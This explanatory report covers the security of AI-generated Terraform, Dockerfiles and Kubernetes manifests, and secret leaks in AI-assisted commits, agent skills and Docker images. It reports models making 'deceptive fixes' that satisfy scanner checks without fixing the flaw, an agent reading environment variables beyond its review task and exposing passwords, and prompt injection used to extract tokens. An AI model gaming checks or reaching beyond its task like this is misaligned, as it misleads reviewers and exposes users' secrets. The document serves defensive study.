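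Many of the rules also have little to do with preventing unauthorized access. The two rules broken most often in the test by Vargas and colleagues require a storage bucket to send notifications when its contents change and to keep a copy of everything in another region. A bank might want both features, but Checkov would fail the bookshop's bucket of cover images for lacking them even though it needs neither.

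Hase, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code*, ran 11 models on 458 Terraform tasks and typically found between five and fifteen broken Checkov rules per file. Checkov graded about 70 percent of them as low or informational and none as critical. The rest were medium or high, so a typical file still had a few findings that deserved attention. The newer OpenAI models didn't break fewer rules than the older ones. They tended to declare more resources, so there were more rules they could break.

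### Giving the scanner's findings back to the model

For each file with findings, Vargas and colleagues showed the model what the scanner had found and asked it once to try again. The table gives the share of valid files that passed before and after this revision.

| Model | Trivy before | Trivy after | Checkov before | Checkov after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 56.8% | 49.7% | 8.5% | 20.8% |
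| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.7% | 61.4% | 0.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.4 improved greatly on Trivy, and Claude and Gemini improved on Checkov, but all three still failed Checkov most of the time. Vargas and colleagues suggest that Trivy's findings are easier to act on because each concerns one setting in one place, while many Checkov rules require adding new components, such as a logging system.

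Claude and Gemini appear to get worse on Trivy. The paper attributes this to leaving out files that had already passed both scanners and didn't need revision, which made the remaining files a harder group. It counts 64 such files for Claude and 60 for Gemini, but those counts can't be right, because only about 35 of Claude's files and 2 of Gemini's had passed Checkov before revision. Most of the other missing files probably stopped being valid Terraform when the model revised them. About 172 of Gemini's files passed Trivy before the revision and about 133 afterwards, so the feedback may really have done some harm.

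Longer loops carry a similar risk. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) followed nearly 6,000 Terraform files through up to five rounds of Checkov feedback. The share of checks that passed rose from 73 percent to 83 percent, then dipped slightly in the last round. In 3.3 percent of cases, a repair clearly broke something that had been secure before. Including files where a check failed for one resource but still passed for another raises the figure to 13.8 percent, and some of those are real mistakes too. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which date from 2024.

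More recent models do better when feedback addresses one problem at a time. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026), who also audited Shaw's data, gave three models 70 faulty files, 50 of them Terraform. A repair counted only if it removed the original finding without introducing a new one. The models repaired 32 to 50 percent of the files in a single attempt, and 68 to 92 percent when given the scanner's feedback and up to two more attempts.

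One of Chauhan's examples shows why a model's fix needs to be scanned again. Checkov had flagged a virtual machine whose disk wasn't encrypted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed the machine's public address but left the disk unencrypted. A reviewer could easily have approved this, since removing a public address looks like a sensible security fix. The second scan flagged the disk again, and the model added encryption on its next attempt.

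But the scanner that gives the feedback also grades the result, so a model can satisfy the rule without solving the problem. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, call this a deceptive fix. Of the 14 repairs to real-world files that they could examine closely, they classify 10 as deceptive. In their main example, a model rearranged a permissions policy until the finding disappeared, but the policy still granted access to everything. This example is doubtful because they identify the rule as CKV2_AWS_11, which Vargas and colleagues list as a rule about network logs. If that's correct, the finding had nothing to do with the permissions, and leaving them unchanged wasn't deceptive. The danger is plausible, but 10 out of 14 is weak evidence of how common it is.

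A model can also act on a scanner finding that it should have ignored. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports this tendency in general code and advises developers to filter out findings that conflict with how they deploy the program. For example, the bookshop's order page has to be open to the internet. If a scanner flags that access and the model closes it, the file will have fewer findings, but customers won't be able to reach the page. Someone therefore has to know which findings to leave out before the loop starts.

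### Training a model to flag weaknesses

Training is another option. In *GENSIAC*, Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) took about 11,000 scripts in which an existing scanner had found weaknesses, and added a comment above each weakness naming it. They then fine-tuned CodeLlama-13B, a small open model, on examples made from these scripts. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a narrow task.

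They scored the model with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only if the model finds most of the real weaknesses and raises few false alarms. The model's score rose from 0.303 to 0.858 for inspecting existing scripts and from 0.276 to 0.771 for writing new ones. The early 2023 version of GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 0.592 for inspecting and 0.549 for writing without the extra training.

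These scores measure whether the model flags a weakness, not whether it avoids one. In one example from the paper, the trained model writes a script that creates a user with the line `password: secret` and adds a comment above it warning about hard-coded secrets, but leaves the password in place. Li and colleagues explain that a model often can't fix such a problem alone because it has no information about where the company keeps its passwords. The warning doesn't help if an agent deploys the file before anyone reads it.

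The scripts were also for Ansible, Chef and Puppet, which mostly configure existing machines, so the results may not carry over to Terraform. When Li and colleagues trained the model on Chef and Puppet and tested it on Ansible, its score for writing scripts rose only from 0.371 to 0.417.

### Newer models

All these results are for models that are no longer the best available, and some evidence suggests that newer ones do better. In *Can Language Models Generate Secure Terraform Code?*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz ran a smaller test of Claude Opus 4.5, a later version of the model that managed 31 passes out of 134, on four storage tasks. All 36 of its files were valid. When the request didn't mention security, 4 out of 12 files passed Checkov, and when the request listed the rules, 11 out of 12 did. The difference is large, though storage tasks are among the easier ones and 12 files is a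 very small sample.

The same test shows that a scanner can pass an invalid file. GPT-5.4's files also passed Checkov 11 times out of 12 at the most detailed level, although only 2 of the 12 were valid. When Terraform can't read a file, Checkov often can't either, so it checks no rules and reports no failures.

GenIaC-SecBench shows less progress. On the simple tasks, GPT-5 averaged 9.45 findings per resource, about a quarter fewer than the older GPT-4o's 12.30 but still far more than the human files. Neither of the main benchmarks includes Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6-Sol, which shared first place in Veracode's October test of application code. They also don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

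Neither benchmark gave the models an existing project to work in. Half of Vargas and colleagues' requests included one example of a secure configuration, but this made almost no difference to the scanner results. A coding agent in the bookshop's repository could read all the existing Terraform files and run Checkov before opening a pull request. That might help more, since Pearce and colleagues found that Copilot tended to write safer code when the file's existing code was safe. If the existing files are insecure, the agent may copy their flaws.

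## Generated Dockerfiles and Kubernetes manifests, line by line

A coding agent that writes the bookshop's Terraform files will often write its Dockerfile and Kubernetes manifest too. Researchers have tested how well models repair such files, but there is very little evidence on how secure the files are when a model writes them from scratch. The Dockerfile and manifest below are therefore constructed examples rather than model output, though every mistake in them is common.

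### A Dockerfile that builds and runs

Suppose a developer asks for a Dockerfile for the order service and mentions that the libraries come from the shop's private package server. A plausible answer would be:

```dockerfile
FROM python:latest
WORKDIR /app
COPY . .
ARG PIP_INDEX_URL
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
CMD ["python", "server.py"]
```

The image builds, the order page loads and the tests pass.

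`FROM python:latest` starts from whichever Python image is currently tagged "latest". The publisher can move that tag at any time, so the same file may produce a different image next month even if the bookshop's repository hasn't changed. The base image also brings its own flaws. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 public images, selected by their own downloads plus those of images built on them. In 93 percent of them, at least one scanner reported a critical vulnerability. Such flaws spread because an image shares the layers of its base. Alpine, a small Linux image, has 11.8 billion downloads of its own, and images built on it add about 71 billion.

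`COPY . .` copies the whole project folder. On a developer's laptop, that folder can include `.env`, a settings file that often contains live passwords, and `.git`, which holds every earlier version of the code. Docker copies both unless a `.dockerignore` file excludes them.

`ARG PIP_INDEX_URL` declares a build argument, a value that the developer supplies when starting the build. Python's installer, pip, reads the package server's address from a variable with this name, and here the address includes the access token. Docker records the value in the image's history, so anyone who can pull the image can read the token by running `docker history --no-trunc`. Docker's rule about secrets in build arguments flags suspicious variable names, so it would miss this one.

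The last mistake is the missing `USER` instruction. Without it, the program runs as root, because this base image doesn't set another user. An attacker who exploits a bug to run commands can then change any file in the container and has a better chance of breaking out into the host machine.

A corrected version could look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM python:3.13-slim@sha256:<digest>
WORKDIR /app
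COPY requirements.txt .
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=pip_index,env=PIP_INDEX_URL \
    pip install -r requirements.txt
COPY server.py .
USER 10001
CMD ["python", "server.py"]
```

`<digest>` stands for a 64-character fingerprint that identifies one exact image. The two `COPY` lines copy only the files the program needs, `USER` switches to an account without special rights, and a secret mount now provides the token.

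If the bookshop pins its base image, it won't get security fixes for that image until somebody changes the digest. In Kapelinski and colleagues' data, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerability findings, compared with 1,085 for older ones. In *Closing the Gap*, Hösl, Hofmann and Stöckle (2026) studied 11,470 Dockerfiles at a large industrial company and found that the median file hadn't changed for 838 days. Pinning is therefore a good idea only if a person or an automated tool regularly proposes a newer digest.

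### Why deleting a secret doesn't remove it

An obvious fix for the copied `.env` file is to delete it at the end:

```dockerfile
COPY . .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
RUN rm .env
```

The image still contains the `.env` file, because each instruction has its own layer. The first layer holds the file, and the third holds only a marker that hides it. A container started from the image therefore shows no `.env` file, and the fix appears to work. Anyone who pulls the image downloads all three layers and can unpack the first with an ordinary archive tool to read the passwords. If the bookshop builds other services on this image, they will contain the same layer.

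Deleting a file keeps it out of the image if the same instruction creates and deletes it, because Docker saves the layer only when the instruction finishes. A single `RUN` line can download a key, use it and delete it without leaving a copy in the layer. This doesn't work for a file added with `COPY`, because Docker saves that layer before a later instruction can delete the file. It doesn't work for build arguments either, because Docker stores their values in the image's history rather than in a file.

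With a secret mount, Docker never writes the secret to a layer. The developer starts the build with `docker build --secret id=pip_index,env=PIP_INDEX_URL .`, which reads the value from an environment variable on the developer's machine. Docker then passes the value only to the `RUN` instruction that requests it, as a temporary file or, in this example, as an environment variable.

The mount doesn't control what the command does with the secret, though. If an installation script writes the server's address to a settings file, Docker will save that file in the layer like any other. The corrected Dockerfile also doesn't change images the bookshop has already published, so the bookshop still has to revoke the old token.

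### A manifest with too many rights

Suppose the order service reads the shop's opening hours from a Kubernetes settings object called `shop-hours`, and the first attempt to deploy it fails with a permission error. If the developer asks an assistant to make it work, the result might include these lines from the deployment and from the role for its service account:

```yaml
containers:
  - name: orders
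    image: bookshop/orders:1.4
    securityContext:
      privileged: true
---
rules:
  - apiGroups: ["*"]
    resources: ["*"]
    verbs: ["*"]
```

`privileged: true` removes most of the barriers between the container and the machine it runs on. An intruder who controls the program inside the container can probably take over that machine and every other container on it. According to *KubeCap* (2026), which proposes a way to trim container rights, developers often choose this setting to avoid complicated permission debugging. Even without this setting, containers start with a default set of special system rights, called capabilities, and many programs don't need most of them.

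The asterisks in the role mean "everything", so the service account can read all the Secrets in its namespace, delete other services and start new containers. The manifest also sets no resource limits, so a memory leak in the order service could starve other programs on the same machine of memory. That is mostly a reliability problem, although an attacker could cause it by flooding the service with requests.

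Here are the same parts with narrower rights:

```yaml
containers:
  - name: orders
    image: bookshop/orders:1.4
    resources:
      requests: {cpu: 100m, memory: 128Mi}
      limits: {cpu: 500m, memory: 256Mi}
    securityContext:
      runAsNonRoot: true
      allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
      capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
---
rules:
  - apiGroups: [""]
    resources: ["configmaps"]
    resourceNames: ["shop-hours"]
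    verbs: ["get"]
```

The role now allows the program to read one named object and do nothing else. `runAsNonRoot` prevents the container from starting if it would run as root. Kubernetes can check this only when the image specifies the user by number, so the Dockerfile uses `USER 10001` instead of a name.

Some of these values depend on facts about the bookshop. Somebody has to measure how much memory the program uses, and the role is right only if the program reads no object except `shop-hours`.

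### Which mistakes matter most

The leaked token is the most urgent mistake in the Dockerfile, because anyone who can pull the image can use it immediately. Running as root helps an attacker only after they have got into the container, so its importance depends on what the container does. The order service, which handles requests from strangers all day, is a much easier target than a container that resizes the shop's own cover photos every night with no outside input. It can be hard to tell whether a container has outside input, though. For example, a nightly job that prints reports from the order database reads names and addresses that customers typed in.

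Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, applied a similar test to 250 scanner findings in code that security researchers had published with their papers. A finding counted as a plausible risk only if the flagged code could run in realistic use and an outsider could influence its input. Ten findings met this standard, 102 were worth fixing as a precaution, and 138 were false alarms. The sample included five examples of each of the 50 most widespread kinds of finding, so these proportions don't apply to scanner results in general, and research code differs from a live web service. But the same two criteria are a sensible way to decide which container findings to fix first.

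Models can do some of this sorting if they can explore the code. In Rani and Rossow's test, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the researchers' labels 92 percent of the time but recognised only 4 of the 10 plausible risks. GPT-5.6 recognised 9 of them but wrongly flagged about 6 others. When serious findings are this rare, a model can have high overall accuracy and still miss most of them.

### How often models write files like these

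Jha et al. (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of AI coding risks, state that generated Dockerfiles and manifests often reproduce bad practices from public repositories, such as running as root, unpinned base images and missing resource limits. Of the two studies they cite for this, one examined open-source Kubernetes manifests and the other tested models on repairing existing files. Neither measured files that a model had written from scratch. Jha et al. also note that researchers usually test models on repairing human-written configuration, not on writing new configuration.

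A limited search of research papers found no study that had models write Dockerfiles and then measured how secure the files were, though one may exist. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) has agents write Dockerfiles for software projects but does not measure their security. Its main score is whether the project's tests then pass, and its other measures include cost, running time and image size. The bookshop's first Dockerfile could pass such a test with the token still in its history.

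The evidence for Kubernetes is also thin. Shaw's comparison of models and engineers included some manifests, but its software for counting resources worked poorly on them. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) gives figures for infrastructure code as a whole. In scenarios prone to security mistakes, 75 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 56 percent of Gemini's were insecure and came without a warning. The shares fell to 44 and 34 percent when the request expressed concern about security. Like the early Copilot tests, the paper used scenarios chosen to invite mistakes, so its figures don't show how often mistakes happen in everyday use.

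Existing files give some idea of what models learn from. At the company that Hösl and colleagues studied, the scanner Trivy flagged 82 percent of Dockerfiles for running as root. Some of these are false alarms, because the base image may already switch to an ordinary user, which a scanner that reads only the Dockerfile can't detect. But Kapelinski and colleagues checked finished images, where an inherited user is visible, and found no dedicated user in 79 percent of them.

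Trivy found at least one problem in 99 percent of the company's Dockerfiles, but that figure overstates the risk. One of the two most common findings was a missing health check instruction, which Kubernetes ignores because it has its own health checks. Models probably copy the habit of running as root, but neither study separated AI-written files from human-written ones, so these figures can't show whether models do it more often than people.

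### Repairing Kubernetes files

There is more evidence about repairs. In *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026) first worked out what kinds of mistakes developers struggle with. They collected 2,662 posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, used software to group them by topic, and had two practitioners name the groups and merge them into five categories. They also compared early and stable versions of 73 Kubernetes projects to see which faults the developers had fixed.

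| Category | Example | Share of posts | Faults fixed by the stable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and privileges | A program can gain root rights | 23.8% | 16% |
| Resources and health checks | A container has no memory limit | 21.5% | 55% |
| Encryption and permissions | A password is in plain text | 20.3% | 17% |
| Image and network security | The image has the tag "latest" | 19.0% | 24% |
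| File system | A program can overwrite system files | 15.4% | 43% |

The shares of posts show what developers ask about, not how common each fault is. The last column shows that developers fixed over half of the resource and health-check faults, which can make a service crash or slow down, but only about a sixth of the access faults, which usually cause no visible trouble. Three scanners found 14,375 distinct faults in 10,000 manifests from GitHub, but rated 60 percent of them as low severity and only 1.5 percent as high.

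Ghorab and colleagues then asked six models to repair 10,000 configuration files. They counted a file as corrected if it matched Kubernetes' official schema and none of the three scanners still reported a fault in it. The schema defines the fields a manifest can contain and the type of value each one takes. The table shows the results for the two models with the highest final scores.

| What the model had to work with | GPT-5.4: corrected | GPT-5.4: new faults | DeepSeek R1: corrected | DeepSeek R1: new faults |
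|---|---|---|---|---|
| The file alone | 44.4% | 391 | 38.4% | 409 |
| The file and the type of fault | 89.9% | 519 | 87.5% | 514 |
| The same, plus a description of the fault | 90.6% | 392 | 88.7% | 409 |
| The same, plus schema enforcement | 98.6% | 79 | 98.5% | 91 |

Telling the models the type of fault made the biggest difference, partly because they then returned usable files more often. When GPT-5.4 got only the file, 30 percent of its answers were too malformed for software to read. When it was also told the type of fault, the share fell to 2 percent.

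The schema enforcement in the last row comes from Kubecurity, a tool that runs before and after the model. It uses fixed rules to correct indentation, fill in missing required fields, convert values of the wrong type and remove invalid sections. Even the weakest of the six models, Qwen 2.5-7B, reached 94 percent with it.

The original files had 13,495 distinct faults. With Kubecurity, GPT-5.4's repairs added 79 new ones, or about one for every 170 original faults, and DeepSeek R1's added 91. The counts without Kubecurity are less trustworthy because the number of new faults is the same in the first and third experiments for five of the six models, and differs by one for GPT-5.4. This looks like a copying error, so the paper's claim that a description of the fault reduces new ones is doubtful.

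Ghorab and colleagues acknowledge that their checks don't guarantee that a corrected service will run safely or behave as before. For example, if Kubecurity removes a section that contains a mistake, the service may lose something it needs. A repair can also satisfy a rule without protecting anything. The paper recommends base64 encoding as one remedy for a plain-text password, but base64 only rewrites the password in a form that anyone can decode.

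### Repairs that depend on the running system

A fix can clear every scanner warning and still break the service. Suppose a scanner flags that the order service can open connections to any address, and a model writes a network policy that blocks all outgoing traffic. The warning disappears, but the service can no longer reach its database.

Shaikh (2026), in *Does Runtime Topology Context Improve LLM-Generated Kubernetes Security Patches?*, tested whether models avoid such mistakes when they have information about the running system. Shaikh built a mock healthcare cluster with 36 deployments and planted 31 faults in it. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried to repair each fault twice, first with only the scanner's finding and the current deployment file. For the second attempt, they also got details from the live cluster, such as which services called each other, which ports they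 used and which Secrets each service was allowed to read.

For 25 of the faults, a good repair was meant to depend on the cluster. On these, the extra information raised the share of correct repairs from 11 percent to 78 percent. For the other 6, the finding contained everything the model needed, and the models got 23 of 24 repairs right with or without the extra information. A longer prompt alone is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement.

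The test's design explains part of the improvement, though. For many of the faults, a repair counted as correct only if it contained a particular value, such as the exact name of an existing Secret. A model without access to the cluster could only guess that name. Shaikh also chose how many faults of each kind to include and doesn't know how common they are in real clusters. The scoring software inspected the repairs but didn't run them, so it could reject a working repair that granted slightly too much access. Shaikh works at Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring running systems and so benefits from the conclusion that information about those systems is valuable.

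Without the cluster details, the models typically failed by writing a standard security fix that removed the scanner's finding but would have broken the service. Many of these repairs could have counted as corrected in Ghorab and colleagues' test, which didn't check whether anything still worked. Ye, Le and Babar's *LLMSecConfig* (2025) has the same limitation. This earlier system scans and repairs a manifest repeatedly until the findings are gone or it runs out of attempts. It reached a 94 percent success rate on 1,000 real manifests, according to Shaikh, but it had no information about which services called each other.

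The cluster details helped most when the model only had to copy a name. Correct repairs rose from 0 to 19 out of 20 for passwords stored in images, and by the same amount for network rules. For access roles, they rose only from 1 to 6 out of 16. The models often limited the role to the right kind of object but did not name the specific object. In the bookshop's manifest, this would let the order service read every settings object in its namespace instead of only `shop-hours`.

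Extra information sometimes did harm. For one fault that needed only a small addition to the file, the models were also told which image the service was running. Three of the four changed the image, which would have cut the service's connections to two other services.

Sgan Cohen, Malul and colleagues (2025), in *KubeGuard*, also used information from a running cluster, but to find out which permissions a program needs. Their system gives a model a summary of the cluster's logs and prompts it to write a new role or narrow an existing one. With GPT-4o, an older model, the system had an F1 score of 1.00 for writing new roles and 0.953 for narrowing existing ones, though on only two test applications. It presents the roles as recommendations, so a person decides whether to apply them.

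That person needs to know about work that happens rarely. Shaikh's system looks at the last five minutes of calls by default, so its map may omit a service that didn't communicate during that time. Logs cover longer periods but can also miss rare work. If the bookshop's yearly stocktake needs a permission that nothing used during the logged period, a role based on those logs may lack that permission, and the shop may not notice until the next stocktake fails.

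## Secrets in AI-assisted commits and container images

The bookshop's order service depends on several secrets, including the package server's token, the database password and the cloud credentials that Terraform uses. Developers accidentally published secrets like these long before AI wrote code. In 2025 they added 28.65 million secrets to public GitHub commits, 34 percent more than in 2024, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells secret detection, also found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets about twice as often as the average commit for part of the year. The figures don't show that Claude Code caused the gap, which had closed by December.

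The total rose because people committed much more code. The number of secrets per commit fell slightly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public commits | 1.36 billion | 1.94 billion |
| New secrets | 21.4 million | 28.65 million |
| Secrets per 1,000 commits | 15.7 | 14.8 |

(The 2024 figures follow from the growth rates that GitGuardian gives.)

Commits with Claude Code's signature contained roughly 260,000 secrets, or 0.9 percent of the year's total. That is equal to less than 4 percent of the increase of about 7 million. AI tools may have added many more by helping people write more code, but these figures can't show how many.

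### How GitGuardian recognises an AI commit

GitGuardian uses the same kind of signatures as Vibe Security Radar to identify AI-assisted commits. It counts a commit if a known AI bot account made or pushed it, or if the commit message has a "Co-Authored-By" line with an AI tool's email address.

Whether a commit has such a line depends partly on the tool's settings. Claude Code lets users replace its line with any text, and the default for Copilot's line in one popular editor changed in three consecutive releases (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, 2026). Merging several commits into one can also hide the line, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which checked 197 repositories with a commercial detector of AI-written text. In 61 of them, the detector classified the README as AI-written, although the commit history had no trace of a coding agent. Developers may have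 used a chatbot only for the README, but GitGuardian's "human" commits probably include a lot of code that AI helped to write.

Agents' commits are hard to identify reliably without their signatures. Horikawa and colleagues hid the signatures and trained detectors to recognise agents' commits from the remaining text and code, but only about a third of the commits their best detector flagged were by agents.

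Signatures also reveal some tools more often than others. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found that Claude Code appears mostly in commits, while OpenAI's Codex appears in pull requests and hardly at all in commits. GitGuardian's comparison therefore covers signed Claude Code commits, not AI coding in general. A few busy projects may also strongly influence the results. In *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026), ten of 3,533 repositories accounted for 41 percent of all declared AI use. GitGuardian excludes repositories with extreme leak rates, which should reduce this problem.

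### How the leak rate changed during 2025

Signed Claude Code commits rose from 22 in January to 2.16 million in December. Their leak rate peaked in August at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits, about 2.4 times the human rate. It then fell steadily to 13 per 1,000 in December, about the same as the human rate.

Most news reports repeat the yearly averages, 3.2 percent for Claude Code and 1.5 percent for all public commits. The Claude Code figure doesn't fit the monthly data, because an average of 32 per 1,000 can't be higher than the worst month, which was 31. The average should be well below 31, since December had a lower rate and more than a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits. For the yearly figure to be right, the other eleven months would have had to average about 39 per 1,000. GitGuardian may have filtered or counted the two sets of figures differently, but it doesn't explain the discrepancy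 in its report.

GitGuardian describes the 1.5 percent figure as the share of commits containing a secret, but it equals the number of secrets divided by the number of commits. A commit with ten passwords would count ten times, so the real share is probably lower.

GitGuardian connects the autumn decline with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in late September 2025. A better model may well have helped, but the rate had started to fall before then. The commits were changing too. From April, Claude Code's commits had about twice as many lines as other commits on average, and by the end of the year the two were about equal. (Elsewhere the same report describes Claude Code's commits as "consistently larger" even then, so this is uncertain.)

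### Whether Claude Code caused the leaks

OECD's *AI Coding Assistants Drive Surge in Secret Leaks on GitHub* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents, presents GitGuardian's comparison as cause and effect. According to the entry, AI coding tools "doubled the rate of secret leaks" compared with human developers, but there are several other explanations for the difference in rates.

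Commit size could account for most of the gap. If secrets are equally common per line whoever writes the code, a commit that is twice as long will contain twice as many on average. At the August peak, Claude Code's commits had 2.4 times as many secrets as human commits. If they were also twice as long, their rate per line was only about 1.2 times the human rate. This estimate is rough because a few enormous commits can distort an average. But Horikawa and colleagues found a similar difference in size in established projects, where the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit changed 21.

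The type of project also affects how many secrets end up in commits. Somebody building a website over a weekend has to connect a database, a payment service and an email service within the first few commits, while somebody fixing a bug in a ten-year-old library usually adds no keys. If people use Claude Code more for new websites, its commits will contain more secrets even if it handles each key as carefully as a person would. Many of its users may also be beginners, since the number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, and beginners probably leak more secrets with or without AI.

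In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) controlled for some of this by taking human pull requests only from repositories where agents also worked, during the same months. Kraishan searched the added lines for text that looked like a hardcoded credential, one written directly into the file, and found it in 0.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 2.2 percent of the human ones. That suggests agents leak less than people, though more than half of the agents' pull requests came from Codex, whose rate was 0.5 percent. Many of the agents' pull requests also came from repositories that weren't in the human sample.

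Claude Code's rate in that study was 3.3 percent, or 8 of 241 pull requests. This seems to support GitGuardian only weakly, because the human rate would predict about 5. The median Claude Code pull request also changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people.

A person also decides what to commit, at least when using an assistant. GitGuardian makes this point and warns against reading the gap as "a simple tool failure". The company benefits when businesses worry about leaks, whether people or tools cause them, but it published the December figure that weakens its own headline.

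In a controlled comparison, researchers would give the same tasks to developers of similar experience and randomly choose who works with an agent. The tasks, such as connecting a program to a test database, should require a real credential. Everyone would need the same secret scanner, or none, since a scanner that blocks commits could hide a difference between the groups. The researchers would count working secrets per finished task, because a count per commit depends on how people divide up their work. They would also record what the agent wrote before the person edited it, to separate the tool's mistakes from the user's.

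Such an experiment would have to be large if leaks were as rare as in GitGuardian's data. Each group would need to complete about 1,500 tasks for the experiment to reliably detect a rise in the leak rate from 1.5 to 3 percent. Tasks that tempt people to hardcode a password would produce more leaks and require fewer participants, but, like the early Copilot tests, they would overstate how often leaks happen in ordinary work.

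### How a secret escapes

A model can't guess the bookshop's database password, but the password can still end up in the code. The model may write `password = "changeme"` as a placeholder, which the developer replaces with the real password and commits. Or the model may copy the real password from another file or the conversation. A scanner would find the same line in both cases, although the first is mostly the developer's mistake and the second mostly the model's.

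Configuration files for agents have become another common place for hardcoded secrets. Many agents call outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to databases, search engines and other services. A configuration file lists the tools and how to start them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 worked. It partly blames the tools' setup guides, which often show an API key or a full database address, including the password, inside the file. A developer who follows such a guide and commits the file leaks the key, even if no AI model made a mistake.

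When a user pastes a settings file into a prompt, any password in it ends up on the AI provider's servers and possibly in a saved copy of the conversation. People also expose secrets when they share keys in tools such as Slack and Jira to solve urgent problems. In GitGuardian's data from companies, 28 percent of incidents happened entirely outside code, in tools like these.

An agent that runs under the developer's account can also find a secret without anyone pasting it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Nothing in the developer's request for a review suggested that passwords would be involved.

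Claude Code's permission system created a less obvious leak. When the agent asks for approval to run a command, the user can choose "don't ask again", and Claude Code then saves the approved command in a settings file inside the project. If the command contains a password, so does the file, and the next commit may publish it. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 different secrets in 1,994 public repositories. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) breaks this down into 1,122 in local settings files and 1,160 in older commits, shared settings and chat transcripts. These add up to 2,282, so one of the counts must cover something that the other leaves out.

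Reviewers are likely to miss this kind of leak because the file isn't part of the program and the developer never typed anything into it. Adding the file to `.gitignore`, the list of files Git should leave out of commits, prevents the leak only if the file isn't already in the repository.

Agents can also publish confidential material in screenshots. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports that the leak affected more than 300 organisations and included billing records. A scanner that reads only text would miss a password in a screenshot.

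Secrets can also leak when a program prints them to a log, or when a container image keeps a file that the developer thought they had deleted. There is more evidence about these two routes.

### Leaks in agent skills

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that teaches an agent a particular task, such as collecting data from websites. People share skills in online marketplaces, and an installed skill usually runs with the same access as the agent. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, a random tenth of those in one large marketplace, and found that 520 (3.1 percent) leaked credentials.

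They first searched the skills for suspicious text and code, which left 3,156 candidates. They ran each one with Claude Code in an isolated container that held fake credentials, each marked so they could trace where it went. Three researchers then checked the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously. Of the 520 skills that leaked credentials, they judged 83 to be malicious and 437 to be carelessly written.

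The most common careless mistake was printing a secret while debugging, which accounted for 1,007 of 1,371 problems. Programmers have always done this, usually with little harm on a private laptop, but an agent reads what its scripts print. A printed login token becomes part of the conversation with the model and goes to the model's provider. An attacker may then be able to extract it by prompt injection, for example through a web page that the agent reads.

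Chen and colleagues state that 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal use, but their own classification makes this doubtful. They put 237 skills in a group that leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs, and included these skills because they leaked under prompt injection. The skills are still unsafe, but someone has to attack them to make them leak.

Of the 107 skills with hardcoded credentials, 72 percent had signs of AI assistance in their commit messages, and the paper suggests that AI tools are spreading the practice. But it doesn't give the same figure for skills without hardcoded credentials. That share could be just as high, because people who write skills for AI agents presumably use those agents for much of their programming.

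### Secrets in public Docker images

*Containers Don't Keep Secrets* (Pagani and Ivanov, 2026), the latest large scan of Docker Hub, found 98,816 possible secrets but could confirm only 199 as working. Pagani and Ivanov selected more than 90,000 accounts, mainly those of popular publishers, large companies and their developers. They scanned every layer of the accounts' images, including layers with files that a later instruction had deleted, for strings in the format of a known type of secret.

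More than half of the candidates were login tokens from seven files of application data. Others were test passwords or random text that happened to fit a pattern. Pagani and Ivanov arrived at 199 by sending providers harmless requests to check whether keys were valid. This check works only for some types of credential, so the real number of dangerous secrets is probably higher. For example, an outsider can't test the password to a database on a private network, but an intruder already inside that network can use it.

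A single working key can give an attacker extensive access. One image contained a Terraform token with administrative access to 27 organisations' infrastructure. Two images from the Apache software projects Doris and Impala contained GitHub tokens that never expired and could have let a stranger change the projects' source code.

Scans like this one also miss secrets that worked only briefly. At every build, some pipelines copied a temporary job token into the image and published the image before the job had finished. An attacker watching for new images could have used the token in the minutes before the job ended, but a scan weeks later would find only an expired token.

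Morag (2025), in *Thousands of Exposed Secrets Found on Docker Hub, Putting Organizations at Risk*, reports that a scan by the security company Flare found 10,456 images uploaded in November 2025 that contained at least one exposed key. Limiting the results to high and critical severity left 205 accounts, and Flare could link 101 of them to companies. One of the most frequent mistakes was copying the whole project folder, including `.env`, into the image, as the bookshop's first Dockerfile does. Some of the images came from the personal accounts of employees and contractors, which a company's own scanners would probably not cover.

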